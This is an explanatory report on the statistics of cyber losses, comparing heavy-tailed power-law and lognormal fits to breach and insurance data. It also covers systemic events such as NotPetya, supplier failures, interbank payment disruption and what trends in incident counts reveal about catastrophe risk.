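One of the first estimates came from Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*. They studied the number of personal identity records lost in each event between 2000 and 2008 and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, whatever the type or size of the organisation. Their explanation starts from Zipf's law, a power law with α = 1, under which the number of organisations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. The largest possible breach at an organisation grows as the organisation's size to the power of 1.3. Together these imply a tail index of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, for the largest breaches. If this is right, breaches have a heavy tail mainly because organisation sizes do, and the size of the largest organisations should limit the size of breaches.

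Eling and colleagues made the broadest set of estimates, using three databases. They took both dollar losses and the number of accounts affected from Advisen. The second database, SAS OpRisk Global Data, lists operational losses of more than $100,000 at companies of all kinds, and they found 2,123 cyber events by searching its text. The third, from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, lists the number of records exposed in American data breaches from 2005 to 2019, but not dollar losses. The table shows their preferred estimates, all from the regression method.

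| Database and measure | Cause | Losses above the threshold | Tail index α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, dollars | malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, dollars | negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, dollars | malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, dollars | negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| Advisen, accounts affected | malicious | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
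| Advisen, accounts affected | negligent | 27 | 0.74 | 0.35 to 1.14 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, records | malicious | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, records | negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber risk has an infinite mean in most cases. Seven of the eight tail-index estimates are below 1, and the evidence is fairly strong for records. For malicious dollar losses, both intervals include 1, so the mean could be finite or infinite. If the Advisen estimate stayed at 0.90, excluding 1 would take about 620 losses above the threshold, and there are 87. For negligent incidents, the estimates from the two databases fall on opposite sides of 1. An infinite variance is much better supported, since every interval lies below 2.

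The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated for a fixed threshold and method. With the Hill estimator and a lower threshold, the Advisen estimate for malicious dollar losses becomes 0.76, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.88, which excludes 1. Eling and colleagues preferred the regression because the Hill estimates were too low in their simulations. For the number of accounts affected by malicious incidents, they tried four rules for choosing the threshold and got 0.64, 0.82, 0.84 and 1.29.

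The tail of cyber losses is not very different from the tails of other business losses. In the SAS data, the same method gives estimates of 1.05 for malicious operational losses that don't involve computers, such as ordinary fraud, and 1.11 for negligent ones. Their intervals overlap heavily with those for cyber losses.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports that the severity of cyber losses is "of the infinite mean type", and that the effect of company size and industry depends on the kind of incident. But it also relies on Advisen data, so it adds less independent support than a second study normally would.

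Ransom payments are a separate source of data because Bitcoin transactions are public. In *Averages don't characterise the heavy tails of ransoms*, Leverett, Jardine and colleagues collected records of 5.4 million payments to addresses they had found in malicious software and ransom notes. The mean payment was $801 and the median $26. The exponents they estimated for payments above $10,000 convert to tail indices of 1.16 to 1.42 for 2013 to 2015, when a power law fitted poorly, and 0.50 to 0.98 for 2016 to 2019. Some of the payments may not have been ransoms, and a ransom is only part of what an attack costs. Like Maillart and Sornette, Leverett and colleagues trace the heavy tail to the victims, because criminals ask for what a victim can afford and wealth has a heavy tail.

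### Evidence for a finite mean

Other researchers prefer distributions with a finite mean. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted lognormals to the sizes of American data breaches, the kind of data in which others had found the heaviest power laws. Eling and colleagues cite Woods and colleagues (2021), who found that a gamma distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, fitted losses better than the alternatives.

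Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses Zywave's Advisen database. Earlier editions reported the geometric mean as the typical loss, a natural choice for a lognormal because its geometric mean equals its median. For 2015 to 2024, however, the geometric mean is $464,000 and the median is $603,000. The geometric mean is lower because the data now include many inexpensive accidental disclosures, perhaps as a result of new laws that require firms to report them. A single lognormal therefore no longer fits the small losses well, though we can infer little from this about the large ones.

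Dacorogna and colleagues studied complaints to the Gendarmerie nationale, the French police force that mostly covers rural areas and the outskirts of towns. The database has more than 200,000 records. They developed an algorithm that models ordinary and extreme losses together and finds the threshold between them automatically. They found that the losses have a finite mean, which they regard as necessary for insurance to work.

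The difference between this result and the Advisen estimates may partly reflect who the victims are. Individuals and small or medium-sized businesses file most of the French complaints, while the largest losses in Advisen come from multinational companies. If the tail depends on the size of the victims, as Maillart and Sornette suggest, losses among small victims should have a thinner tail or at least a lower ceiling. Cyentia Institute's figures fit this explanation. The 95th percentile loss is about 25 times the median among firms with annual revenue below $100 million, and about 120 times among firms with revenue above $10 billion.

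Another possibility is that the largest losses in the databases are wrong. Peters and colleagues point out that recorded losses of $1 billion or more tend to be rounded, and that defendants may never pay court awards in full. The largest losses in their tables include exactly $5 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion (twice) and $1 billion. A few bad figures like these could distort the Hill estimate, which depends heavily on the largest losses.

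They therefore used a trimmed Hill estimator, which leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses and gives extra weight to the largest one that remains, so that trimming doesn't automatically make the tail look lighter. In the example of ten losses, leaving out the $100 million loss lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.74. In finance and administrative services, even slight trimming moved the tail index above 1. In information, professional services and public administration, the tail remained heavy at many thresholds, but the estimates varied widely.

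Trimming is reasonable if the largest figures are errors, but it discards the most important evidence if they are real. Some certainly are real, including Facebook's $5 billion penalty and the NotPetya losses that Merck and FedEx reported to investors. It is better to check the largest losses one by one, as Cyentia's researchers did for the extreme events of 2015 to 2019.

Peters and colleagues calculated the most that a cautious firm worth $1 billion should pay to insure losses of up to a tenth of its wealth. Trimming cut that premium by as much as 86% in finance and more than 99% in information, professional services and public administration. They also simulated an insurer covering all five industries. In a very bad quarter, the combined portfolio lost about 1.5 to 1.9 times the average loss in the five industries' own very bad quarters. For ordinary risks this ratio is below 1, because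 bad quarters in different industries rarely coincide. The simulation assumes very heavy tails, so it shows how they would affect an insurer but isn't further evidence that they exist.

### Why the data cannot separate the two models

The tail of a widely spread lognormal gets steeper as losses grow, but so gradually that over the range with enough data it looks like a power law with α near 1. In a sample of 2,476 losses from the lognormal with the same median and mean as the malicious incidents in Advisen, the Hill estimator would give about 0.82 for the top 87 losses and about 0.74 for the top 156. Eling and colleagues obtained 0.84 and 0.76 from the real losses. An estimate below 1 is therefore weak evidence for an infinite mean, because a distribution with a finite mean would have produced nearly the same number.

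A true power law gives the same tail index at every high threshold, apart from chance variation, while a lognormal gives an index that rises with the threshold. In seven of the eight series in the table above, the regression estimate was higher at the higher of the two thresholds. This slightly favours the lognormal, but most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and any distribution that only gradually approaches a power law could produce the same pattern.

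The lognormal also fits the largest recorded losses well. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) fitted one to 4,667 Advisen losses from 2008 to 2020, with an estimated median of $108,000 and an estimated mean of $16.8 million. A lognormal with that median and mean puts 7.7% of losses above $10 million, 1.6% above $100 million and 0.20% above $1 billion. The actual shares were 5%, 1.4% and 0.17%. So the lognormal predicts slightly too many very large losses, although it is usually criticized for predicting too few. But a power law with α of about 0.9 would also produce the drop from 1.4% to 0.17%, and only about eight losses exceeded $1 billion.

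In both models, a few events account for an extremely large share of total losses. Shevchenko and colleagues found that the largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 events, added up to roughly as much as all the others combined.

The models diverge only further out in the tail. In Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, adjusted to 2024 prices, the median loss is $603,000, the mean is $14 million and the 95th percentile is $32 million. A lognormal with the same median and mean has a 95th percentile near $37 million, so it fits reasonably well up to that percentile. It can be compared with a power law with α = 0.9 that describes only the top 5% of losses, starting at $32 million.

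| Loss above | Chance under the lognormal | Chance under the power law | Power law's chance relative to the lognormal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 48 | 1 in 56 | 0.9 times |
| $1 billion | 1 in 640 | 1 in 440 | 1.4 times |
| $10 billion | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 5 times |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 28,000 | 43 times |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 220,000 | 800 times |

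These are chances per recorded loss, not per year. Eling and colleagues had 5,789 Advisen incidents with a known loss, which is too few to reliably distinguish the lognormal from the power law. In a sample of that size, the lognormal predicts about nine losses above $1 billion and the power law about thirteen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Above $10 billion, the lognormal predicts 0.3 losses and the power law 1.6. Even if the power law were correct, there would be nearly a one in five chance of seeing no loss that large.

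The ratios in the table are also very sensitive to α. A $1 trillion loss is about 50 times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal if α is 1.17, the upper end of the Advisen interval, and about 13,000 times as likely if α is 0.63, the lower end. Hardly any organisation could lose $1 trillion, so a power law fitted to the losses of single organisations must stop holding somewhere before the bottom row.

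The average loss does not show how heavy the tail is either. If the power law stops at $10 billion and smaller losses follow the lognormal, the mean is about $14 million, the same as in the Cyentia Institute's data.

The lognormal's finite mean is little reassurance, because about a third of it comes from the one loss in 640 that exceeds $1 billion. For most practical purposes, the tail is extremely heavy under both models. The choice between them matters mainly for questions about losses larger than any on record.

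### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on public reporting. For a 2026 study, Verizon and CyberAcuView, an organisation that major cyber insurers founded to pool their data, examined 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Of those claims, 38,181 had led to a recorded loss.

The median loss was $83,000, and a tenth of the claims exceeded $920,000. A lognormal that matches both figures would put the threshold for the top 2.5% at about $3.3 million. The actual threshold was $5 million, so by this rough test the tail is heavier than the lognormal's. A power law through the $920,000 and $5 million points has an α of about 0.82, close to several of the estimates from public data.

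But the claims come from companies of very different sizes. The top 2.5% starts at about $1 million for firms with annual revenue below $25 million and at about $22 million for those above $250 million. A mix of lognormals with different medians and spreads can have a heavier tail than a single lognormal. The claims therefore confirm, in a separate dataset, that the tail is heavy, but they don't show that it follows a power law.

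Insurance claims also understate the largest losses. Each policy has a limit, and some costs, such as ransom payments, may have a lower one. Verizon's researchers say only about 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit, too few in their view to affect the analysis. That is reasonable for the median but less clear for the tail, because if all of those claims were among the largest 2.5%, they would be more than a quarter of that group. Large companies also often buy several policies that pay out one after another, and the data may not include the last of them. In incidents involving software suppliers, the top 2.5% of losses exceeded $100 million, and even these figures reflect policy limits, not the full cost.

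Caps like these make the tail look lighter than it is, so the true tail index could be lower than the one estimated from claims. The study also leaves out claims on which insurers paid nothing, usually because the loss was below the customer's deductible. This makes the typical incident look more expensive but has little effect on the tail index, which depends only on losses above a high threshold.

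### Missing and distorted losses

Missing large losses are a more serious problem, and the public data lacks a loss figure for most incidents. Eling and colleagues say that the loss is known for around 5% to 10% of Advisen incidents in each category, but by their own counts it is known for only 2% of negligent incidents and 7.5% of privacy violations. Shevchenko and colleagues found a loss figure for 3.5% of events. About 83% of the events in their data happened in the United States and fewer than 3% in the European Union, so the data may well omit a large loss at a European company.

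Larger losses are more likely to attract lawsuits and journalists, so the missing losses are not a random sample, and their absence biases the estimates as well as making them less precise. Suppose a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the database with a dollar figure. The recorded tail index would then be 0.3 lower than the true one, so a true value of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would appear as 0.9, which implies an infinite one.

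There is good evidence that expensive incidents get more publicity. Cyentia Institute compared its usual data with incidents from Feedly, a service that gathers news about cyber attacks. The median loss for 2024 was $950,000 in the usual data and $28.5 million in the Feedly data. But Cyentia's researchers believe that the record of major incidents is fairly complete. If the database includes nearly every loss above the threshold, size has little effect on whether a loss above it is recorded, and the bias disappears.

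Eling and colleagues tested for this kind of selection using US state laws that require firms to disclose data breaches. If firms had previously reported only their worst incidents, the average recorded incident should have become smaller once a state's law took effect. They found no significant change in most states. This is reassuring about which breaches appear in the database, but less so about dollar figures, because a firm that has to notify its customers of a breach doesn't have to publish the cost.

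Late reporting causes a different error. In the Advisen database, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before the incident was entered. The delay mostly affects counts of recent incidents, but it matters for the tail if the largest losses take longest to appear or to reach their final amount. Lawsuits can add to the cost of a breach for years. Of the 2025 claims in Verizon's study, 60% were still open when the researchers analysed them. The data also tend to include only direct costs, such as the response, lost revenue and legal settlements, so the recorded loss may be incomplete even for a closed case.

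Many studies use the number of records lost because it is easier to find than the cost, but it is a poor substitute, and an infinite mean for records does not imply an infinite mean for cost. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records affected and the money lost. In the Advisen data, negligent incidents affect more accounts on average than malicious ones but cost less. If cost rose only with about the square root of the number of records, so that a breach ten times as large cost about three times as much, a tail index of 0.43 for records would correspond to about 0.9 for dollars. That would reconcile the lowest estimate in the table with the figure for malicious dollar losses, but the data do not support the square-root assumption very well.

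All of these estimates also treat losses as independent, but NotPetya's losses had a common cause. Losses with a common cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the intervals should be wider than those published. Advisen has a category for widespread hacking or identity theft that targets many companies or individuals, but Shevchenko and colleagues found only 11 such events with a known loss. The average loss in those events was $469 million, more than twenty times the average for ordinary malicious data breaches.

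## How does one failure become thousands of losses?

A single failure can reach thousands of organisations by three routes. Malicious software can copy itself between machines that share a flaw. A supplier that many firms use can break down or let an attacker in. A firm whose own computers are working can lose business because a company it depends on has stopped. NotPetya took all three routes. It arrived through a supplier of tax software, spread on its own within victims' networks, and cost the customers of eight large victims an estimated $7.3 billion in profits. Few incidents spread that widely, mainly because firms' systems differ, their networks have internal barriers, and most criminals would rather collect a payment than destroy anything.

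### A thousand firms and one cause

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a loss in any given year, and those losses are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year. The number falls between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years, and a year without any losses comes about once in 23,000 years.

Now suppose that a single cause, with a 1% chance of occurring each year, hits either all the firms or none. On average, 99 years in every 100 have no losses and one has 1,000. Each firm is as likely to have a loss as before, so the average is still ten losses a year. But suppose each loss costs $1 million and one insurer covers all 1,000 firms. To cover the losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, the insurer needs $21 million if failures are independent and $1 billion if they have one cause.

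Real risks usually combine independent losses with losses from a common cause. In the middle column of the table, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own, and a common cause hits every firm about once in 1,000 years.

| | Independent failures | Mostly independent, with a rare common cause | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Losses in a typical year | 10 | 9 | 0 |
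| Standard deviation | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Losses in the worst year in a thousand | 21 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The correlation between any two firms in the mixture is only about 0.1, but the standard deviation is ten times as large as it would be if the firms were independent. Fifty years of records would have a 95% chance of containing no common event, in which case they would look just like the records of 1,000 independent firms. Insuring more firms doesn't protect the insurer from a common event. With 10,000 independent firms, the standard deviation falls from about 31% of the average to 10%, but a cause that hits all 10,000 is as bad relative to the insurer's premiums as one that hits all 1,000 was.

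### Machines that share a flaw

Self-spreading malware runs on one machine, looks for others it can reach, and copies itself to any that have the same weakness. Each new copy does the same, so the outbreak can grow faster than people can respond.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many others each infected machine infects. Suppose each infected machine reaches 20 others before somebody disconnects it. If 10% of machines have the flaw the program exploits, each one infects two more, the number doubles every round, and the twentieth round adds about a million machines. If only 4% have the flaw, each one infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak typically dies out after a handful of machines. Patching only some of the machines can therefore stop an outbreak. If each machine infects exactly one other on average, outbreak sizes have a power law tail with a tail index of 0.5, which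 is heavier than the main estimates for dollar losses. This model treats all machines as equally easy to reach, which they are not, but it explains how similar programs can infect either a few computers or hundreds of thousands.

Patching a computer did not necessarily protect it from NotPetya. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that the malware could take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched machine endangered the rest. Many firms reportedly don't update regularly because they fear updates will interfere with their software.

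Attackers with good automation can also exploit a shared flaw without a worm, by attacking each machine separately. In October 2026, two serious flaws became public in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October, but Amazon had seen attacks four days earlier, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*.

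By early November, however, insurers had received few claims. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer of the insurer Coalition, argues that claims normally arrive weeks after the attacks. He may be right, though Coalition also sells tools for managing this risk. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because one website can receive thousands of attempts.

The same month, intruders changed the temperatures of fridges and freezers at about 700 French supermarkets, and a second wave of attacks in November reached at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026). The French stores belonged to competing chains but reportedly used controllers from the same Danish manufacturer, Danfoss. The chief executive of one chain, Intermarché, put the industry's losses at tens of millions of euros in a single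 day (cited in Mathur, *From supermarkets to airports*, 2026).

### A supplier that many firms share

A supplier's software can carry an attacker's code into its customers' systems. An intruder can also use the access the supplier's staff have to those systems, or steal the data the supplier holds for its customers. Or the supplier's service may stop working.

In 2021 the Cyentia Institute examined 50 of the largest incidents that had harmed several organisations. The median event cost $90 million, compared with about $200,000 for a typical incident, and harmed 31 organisations besides the one at the centre. The largest event harmed 800. The damage spread most often through data that one company held for many others, but compromised software caused the largest losses, $7.4 billion in all. Half of the events involved stolen or misused login details, and those events accounted for 68% of the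 losses.

The number of victims explains only part of the cost. $90 million spread over 32 organisations is about $2.8 million each, or 14 times the cost of a typical incident. But Cyentia chose these events because they were large, so an ordinary incident with several victims probably costs far less.

Some recent cases had more victims than any in that study. In May 2026, intruders broke into Canvas, an online learning platform that many schools and universities use. They claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions, according to Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026), though attackers have a reason to exaggerate.

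A supplier can also pass on a problem from its own suppliers. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, automatically downloaded a security scanner that attackers had tampered with in March 2026. The attackers collected login details from more than 2,500 organisations, and some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026).

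Suppliers also fail by accident, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update to security software. In October 2025, a software flaw let automated processes at Amazon's cloud business change the same data at the same time. According to Uddagiri (2026) in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, the resulting outage lasted about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of companies. Those affected included Lloyds Banking Group, the messaging service Slack and the British tax authority. Accidental outages are usually easier to end than those caused by attacks, because nobody is working against the repair.

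### Lost business at firms that depend on a victim

A victim that cannot operate leaves its customers short of supplies and buys less from its own suppliers. In a conference discussion of the NotPetya study, Gofman (2020) adds that the victim may also give its customers less time to pay and ask for more time to pay its suppliers.

Crosignani and colleagues measured these effects for NotPetya. They identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the malware hit, and 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They compared the profits of these customers and suppliers from 2014 to 2018 with those of similar-sized firms in the same industry and country that had no link to a victim. The comparison is fairly convincing because a manufacturer's choice of shipping company, for example, has little to do with the manufacturer's own computer security.

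After the attack, the customers' operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median for all firms. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported.

That multiple is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion for the customers' loss. The $1.8 billion for the eight victims also uses early figures for FedEx and Merck. Later figures raise it to about $3 billion, which lowers the multiple to about 2.4. If unaffected competitors took over some of the customers' business, the gap between the two groups also overstates the loss to the economy.

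Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry bore nearly all the harm. Their profitability fell by 2.9 percentage points, while customers with more suppliers had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. The damage stopped at the direct customers, probably because they could use cash and bank credit to avoid cutting jobs or investment. Credit was easy to get in 2017, so a similar attack during a financial crisis might spread further.

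Suppliers did suffer when Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber events on a scale from 1 to 5, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells, 2025). The company would bear over half of this cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The other organisations therefore lost less than £950 million in total, or under £190,000 each on average. Parts makers may depend on a single carmaker for much of their income, which would explain why suppliers suffered here and not after NotPetya.

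The Centre made its £1.9 billion estimate without the company's help. Four to six people spent over a month on it, using public data and interviews with firms in the supply chain, and a committee of five experts then reviewed it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US amid risk of Category 5 attack* (2026). Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts put the losses at around £50 million a week during the shutdown. That is only £250 million over five weeks, so the Centre's total must include large costs outside the shutdown or rest on different assumptions.

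The Centre treated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier in 2025 as one event, which it estimated cost £270 million to £440 million. The attacks are a weaker example of a systemic event because the companies seem to have had the same attackers rather than a shared point of failure.

The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 is a clearer case. The company passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. While its systems were down, many hospitals and pharmacies whose own computers worked normally had trouble getting paid. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, lost roughly $3 billion, a figure that leaves out most of the harm to those customers.

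By contrast, what appears to be the largest loss of 2026 fell almost entirely on one company. In October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Business Standard, about $2.85 billion was later frozen or intercepted, and Binance said it would cover the loss itself. That leaves roughly $3.5 billion, more than UnitedHealth lost.

### When a bank cannot send payments

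A failure spreads much faster between banks, because each bank uses the payments it receives to make its own. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated an attack using records of real payments on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They assumed the attacked bank could receive payments but not send any for a whole day, so money piled up there while other banks ran short. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

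In an earlier version of Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), an attack on one of the five most active banks impaired only 6% of the other institutions on average, but these held 38% of the other institutions' assets. In the journal version, the average impairment is 31% of the network. In the earlier version, the failure of a service provider with several large and medium-sized banks as clients impaired 60% of banks by assets.

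Eisenbach and colleagues also found that on 9% of days, a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair at least one of the largest institutions by failing to pay. Including American branches of foreign banks below the same size raised this to 72% of days. In November 2026, Christodoulos Patsalides, the governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, similarly warned about attacks on small institutions, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026).

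Banks could make the damage worse if they were afraid and held back payments to protect their reserves. The missed payments could then exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the American economy. The average shortfall also grows as an attack continues, from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

These cash shortages are not losses, because the missing payments are still at the attacked bank. The Federal Reserve could lend the other banks enough to carry on, although $1 trillion was about a fifth of its balance sheet at the time. No real attack has tested the simulation. The closest case Eisenbach and colleagues describe is an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020 on Finastra, which provides payment services to banks. Finastra disconnected its servers, and some customers temporarily lost access to payments.

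### From the number of victims to the total loss

The total cost of a systemic event depends on how many organisations it hits and how much each one loses, and both can be heavy-tailed. In *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk*, Pal, Duan and colleagues (2025) work out which of the two determines the largest totals when an attack spreads through a supply network.

If each loss is modest but the number of victims, N, is heavy-tailed, then N determines the largest totals. With an average loss of μ, the chance that the total exceeds some very large amount r is

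P(total > r) ≈ P(N > r/μ)

If the average loss is $200,000, a total above $1 billion is about as likely as an event with more than 5,000 victims. An insurer in this position should study how many customers each supplier has, because the details of individual losses hardly matter.

If individual losses are heavy-tailed, one victim can account for most of the total. The chance that the total exceeds a large amount is at least roughly the average number of victims multiplied by the chance that a single loss exceeds that amount. Suppose an event hits 30 firms on average, and each has a 1 in 640 chance of losing more than $1 billion, as in the lognormal fitted to Cyentia Institute's data. The event has at least about a 1 in 21 chance of costing more than $1 billion. This result holds only if the mean loss is finite, which the loss data can neither confirm nor rule out.

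Both results also assume that the victims' losses are independent once the event has begun, because firms have different systems. Pal and colleagues drop this assumption in a third result, which gives upper and lower limits that hold however closely the losses are linked. For example, if two firms each have a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million, the chance that they lose more than $200 million between them is at most 2%.

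With many firms, though, these limits can be too wide to be useful. For the 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of loss, the upper limit on the chance that more than half have a loss in the same year is 100%, even though an average of ten losses a year means that this chance cannot exceed 2%. Pal and colleagues leave for future work the case where the number of victims is heavy-tailed and their losses depend on each other, which may well be the most important case for real catastrophes.

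### Why most incidents stay small

Malware that relies on one flaw can spread only to systems that have it, so differences in organisations' software, versions and settings limit its reach. Barriers inside a network can also confine an intruder. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because its systems were not fully integrated, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Maersk, with less than twice WPP's assets, lost 20 times as much. But WPP may also have lost less because an advertising agency can work without its computers more easily than a port can.

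Backups and a recovery plan limit how long the damage lasts. Columbia SIPA (2022) stresses both separated networks and data recovery in its case study of Maersk. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its volume fell by only 20%, because employees handled the rest by hand. But backups don't help against data theft, which featured in 40% of large cyber claims in the first half of 2025, up from 25% in 2024, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). Allianz adds that good detection and response can reduce the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. That must be close to the best case, and Allianz has an interest in persuading customers to invest in security.

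Quick patching removes the flaw itself, and the makers of widely used software can often release a fix within days. Patching works best when the fix comes out before the attack, as happened with WannaCry. The PHP attackers had a head start of at least four days on the fix.

Criminals' motives may matter as much as any of these defences. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay and time to negotiate with them. Crippling thousands of companies at once would attract governments' attention without bringing in much more money. WannaCry, for example, spread widely but earned its creators very little.

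Governments and their supporters often attack for reasons other than money. Cyentia Institute linked about one in five of the 50 large events it studied to state-affiliated groups, but those events accounted for 58% of the losses. In March 2026 attackers wiped the devices on the corporate network of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and a pro-Iranian group claimed responsibility. The company needed three weeks to restore full operations, and some hospitals postponed procedures. French authorities also blamed Iranian groups for the first attacks on supermarket refrigeration.

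Many victims rely on the same outside specialists to contain an attack, and those specialists can take only so many cases at once. On 29 October 2026 the Israeli company Sygnia turned away about as many victims as it had from January to June, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most of the 16 companies in that article's Reuters survey reported sharp increases in breaches that month. However, Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in incidents, and Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no more severe ones, according to UA.News' *Cybersecurity firms report surge in incidents in October 2026* (2026). If hundreds of companies need help in the same week, some will wait longer and lose more than they would have in a normal week.

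### Which events are catastrophes for insurers

An attack on a famous company doesn't necessarily cost insurers much. Mican, of the risk-modelling firm Moody's, argues in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that most individual cyber events cause attritional losses, which insurers pay from their earnings without calling on their own insurers (reinsurers) or investors in catastrophe bonds. Attacks that spread from a few organisations to thousands are rare. Uddagiri, also of Moody's, writes that 2025 did not produce "a true systemic event", despite the Amazon outage and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

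The Cyber Monitoring Centre, by contrast, classed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover as systemic. The Centre estimates the economic loss to the whole country, while Moody's looks at how insurance claims accumulate. Thousands of firms can lose business without adding to those claims if their policies don't cover the loss. In December 2026 the insurer Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re extended their shared model of malware losses to include losses at firms that depend on a victim. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* (2026) explains that policies differ considerably in whether and how they cover such losses, so the same event could produce very different insured losses.

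Insurers pay some of these losses. Supply chain interruptions made up 15% of the value of large cyber claims at Allianz in the first half of 2025, up from 6% in 2024. Half a year of large claims is a small sample, so a few cases could account for the increase.

Mican still considers long outages at large cloud providers and contagious malware very plausible, and does not conclude that the danger of a catastrophe has fallen. One year without a true systemic event is weak evidence either way.

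## Are cyber losses shifting from frequent and bounded to rare and ruinous?

Reported cyber incidents have become far more common since 2008, and the typical recorded loss has probably grown. Neither trend shows a shift from frequent and bounded losses to rare and ruinous ones, which would require a heavier tail or more events in which one cause hits many organisations. The evidence for either change is weak, but it is also too limited to rule them out. No attack has clearly caused larger losses than NotPetya in the nine years since, but even if such attacks happened once every 20 years on average, nine years without one would be more likely than not.

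### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a country's firms suffer 450 cyber losses a quarter, and the sizes of those losses follow a power law with a tail index (α) of 1.5. The danger could grow because there are more losses, or because every loss triples. The tail could also become heavier, with α falling to 0.9. Or the losses could stay the same in number and size but come from fewer causes, so that hundreds of firms lose money in the same week.

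When losses become more frequent or costlier, large losses keep roughly the same proportion to small ones, and insurers can raise premiums as claims rise. A heavier tail or a rise in common causes changes the kind of risk, not just the amount. When α falls from 1.5 to 0.9, the median loss rises by only about a third, but the typical largest of the 450 losses becomes 18 times as large, so somebody who watched only ordinary incidents would hardly notice the change. A rise in common causes may be even harder to notice, because each firm's own losses look the same as before.

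### How more events produce larger records

Every additional loss is another chance to break the record. Among n losses from a power law with a floor of m dollars, we should expect about n(m/x)^α to exceed x. Setting that number to one and solving for x gives the approximate size of the largest loss:

largest loss ≈ m × n^(1/α)

Cyentia Institute counted about 450 publicly reported incidents a quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. That increase alone makes the typical largest loss in a quarter about 3.5 times as big if α is 1.5, about 8 times as big if α is 0.9, and about 4 times as big under the lognormal that roughly fits Cyentia's loss data. New record losses are therefore no evidence that individual incidents have become more dangerous.

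When α is below 1, the average loss also rises with the number of events. With α at 0.9, the typical quarterly average would be about 23% higher in 2024 than in 2008, even though the chance of any one incident being expensive would not have changed.

The real effect is probably smaller, because incidents have shifted toward smaller firms. In Cyentia's data, firms with annual revenue below $100 million account for a growing share of incidents, while the yearly chance of an incident at a firm with revenue above $100 billion has fallen by a third to a half since 2008. The largest firms tend to have the largest losses, so additional incidents at small firms should be less likely to set records.

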